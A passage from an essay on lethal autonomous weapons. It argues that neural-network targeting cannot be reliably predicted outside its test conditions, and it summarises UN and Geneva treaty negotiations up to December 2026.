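This objection has some force against the word "explain", since a missile with a well-measured error rate may be safer for civilians than an explicable one that misses more often. It is much weaker against the word "predict", because tests predict performance only in conditions like those of the test, and an enemy has every reason to create different ones. Without knowing which features a network uses to tell a military truck from a bus, nobody can say which disguise or weather will make it confuse the two.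 A requirement to explain an attack afterwards is also hard to meet in practice, because a strike drone usually destroys its own recording.

In late 2025, more than 150 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The main talks take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. A group of government experts there had until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026, but as of December 2026 none is in force.
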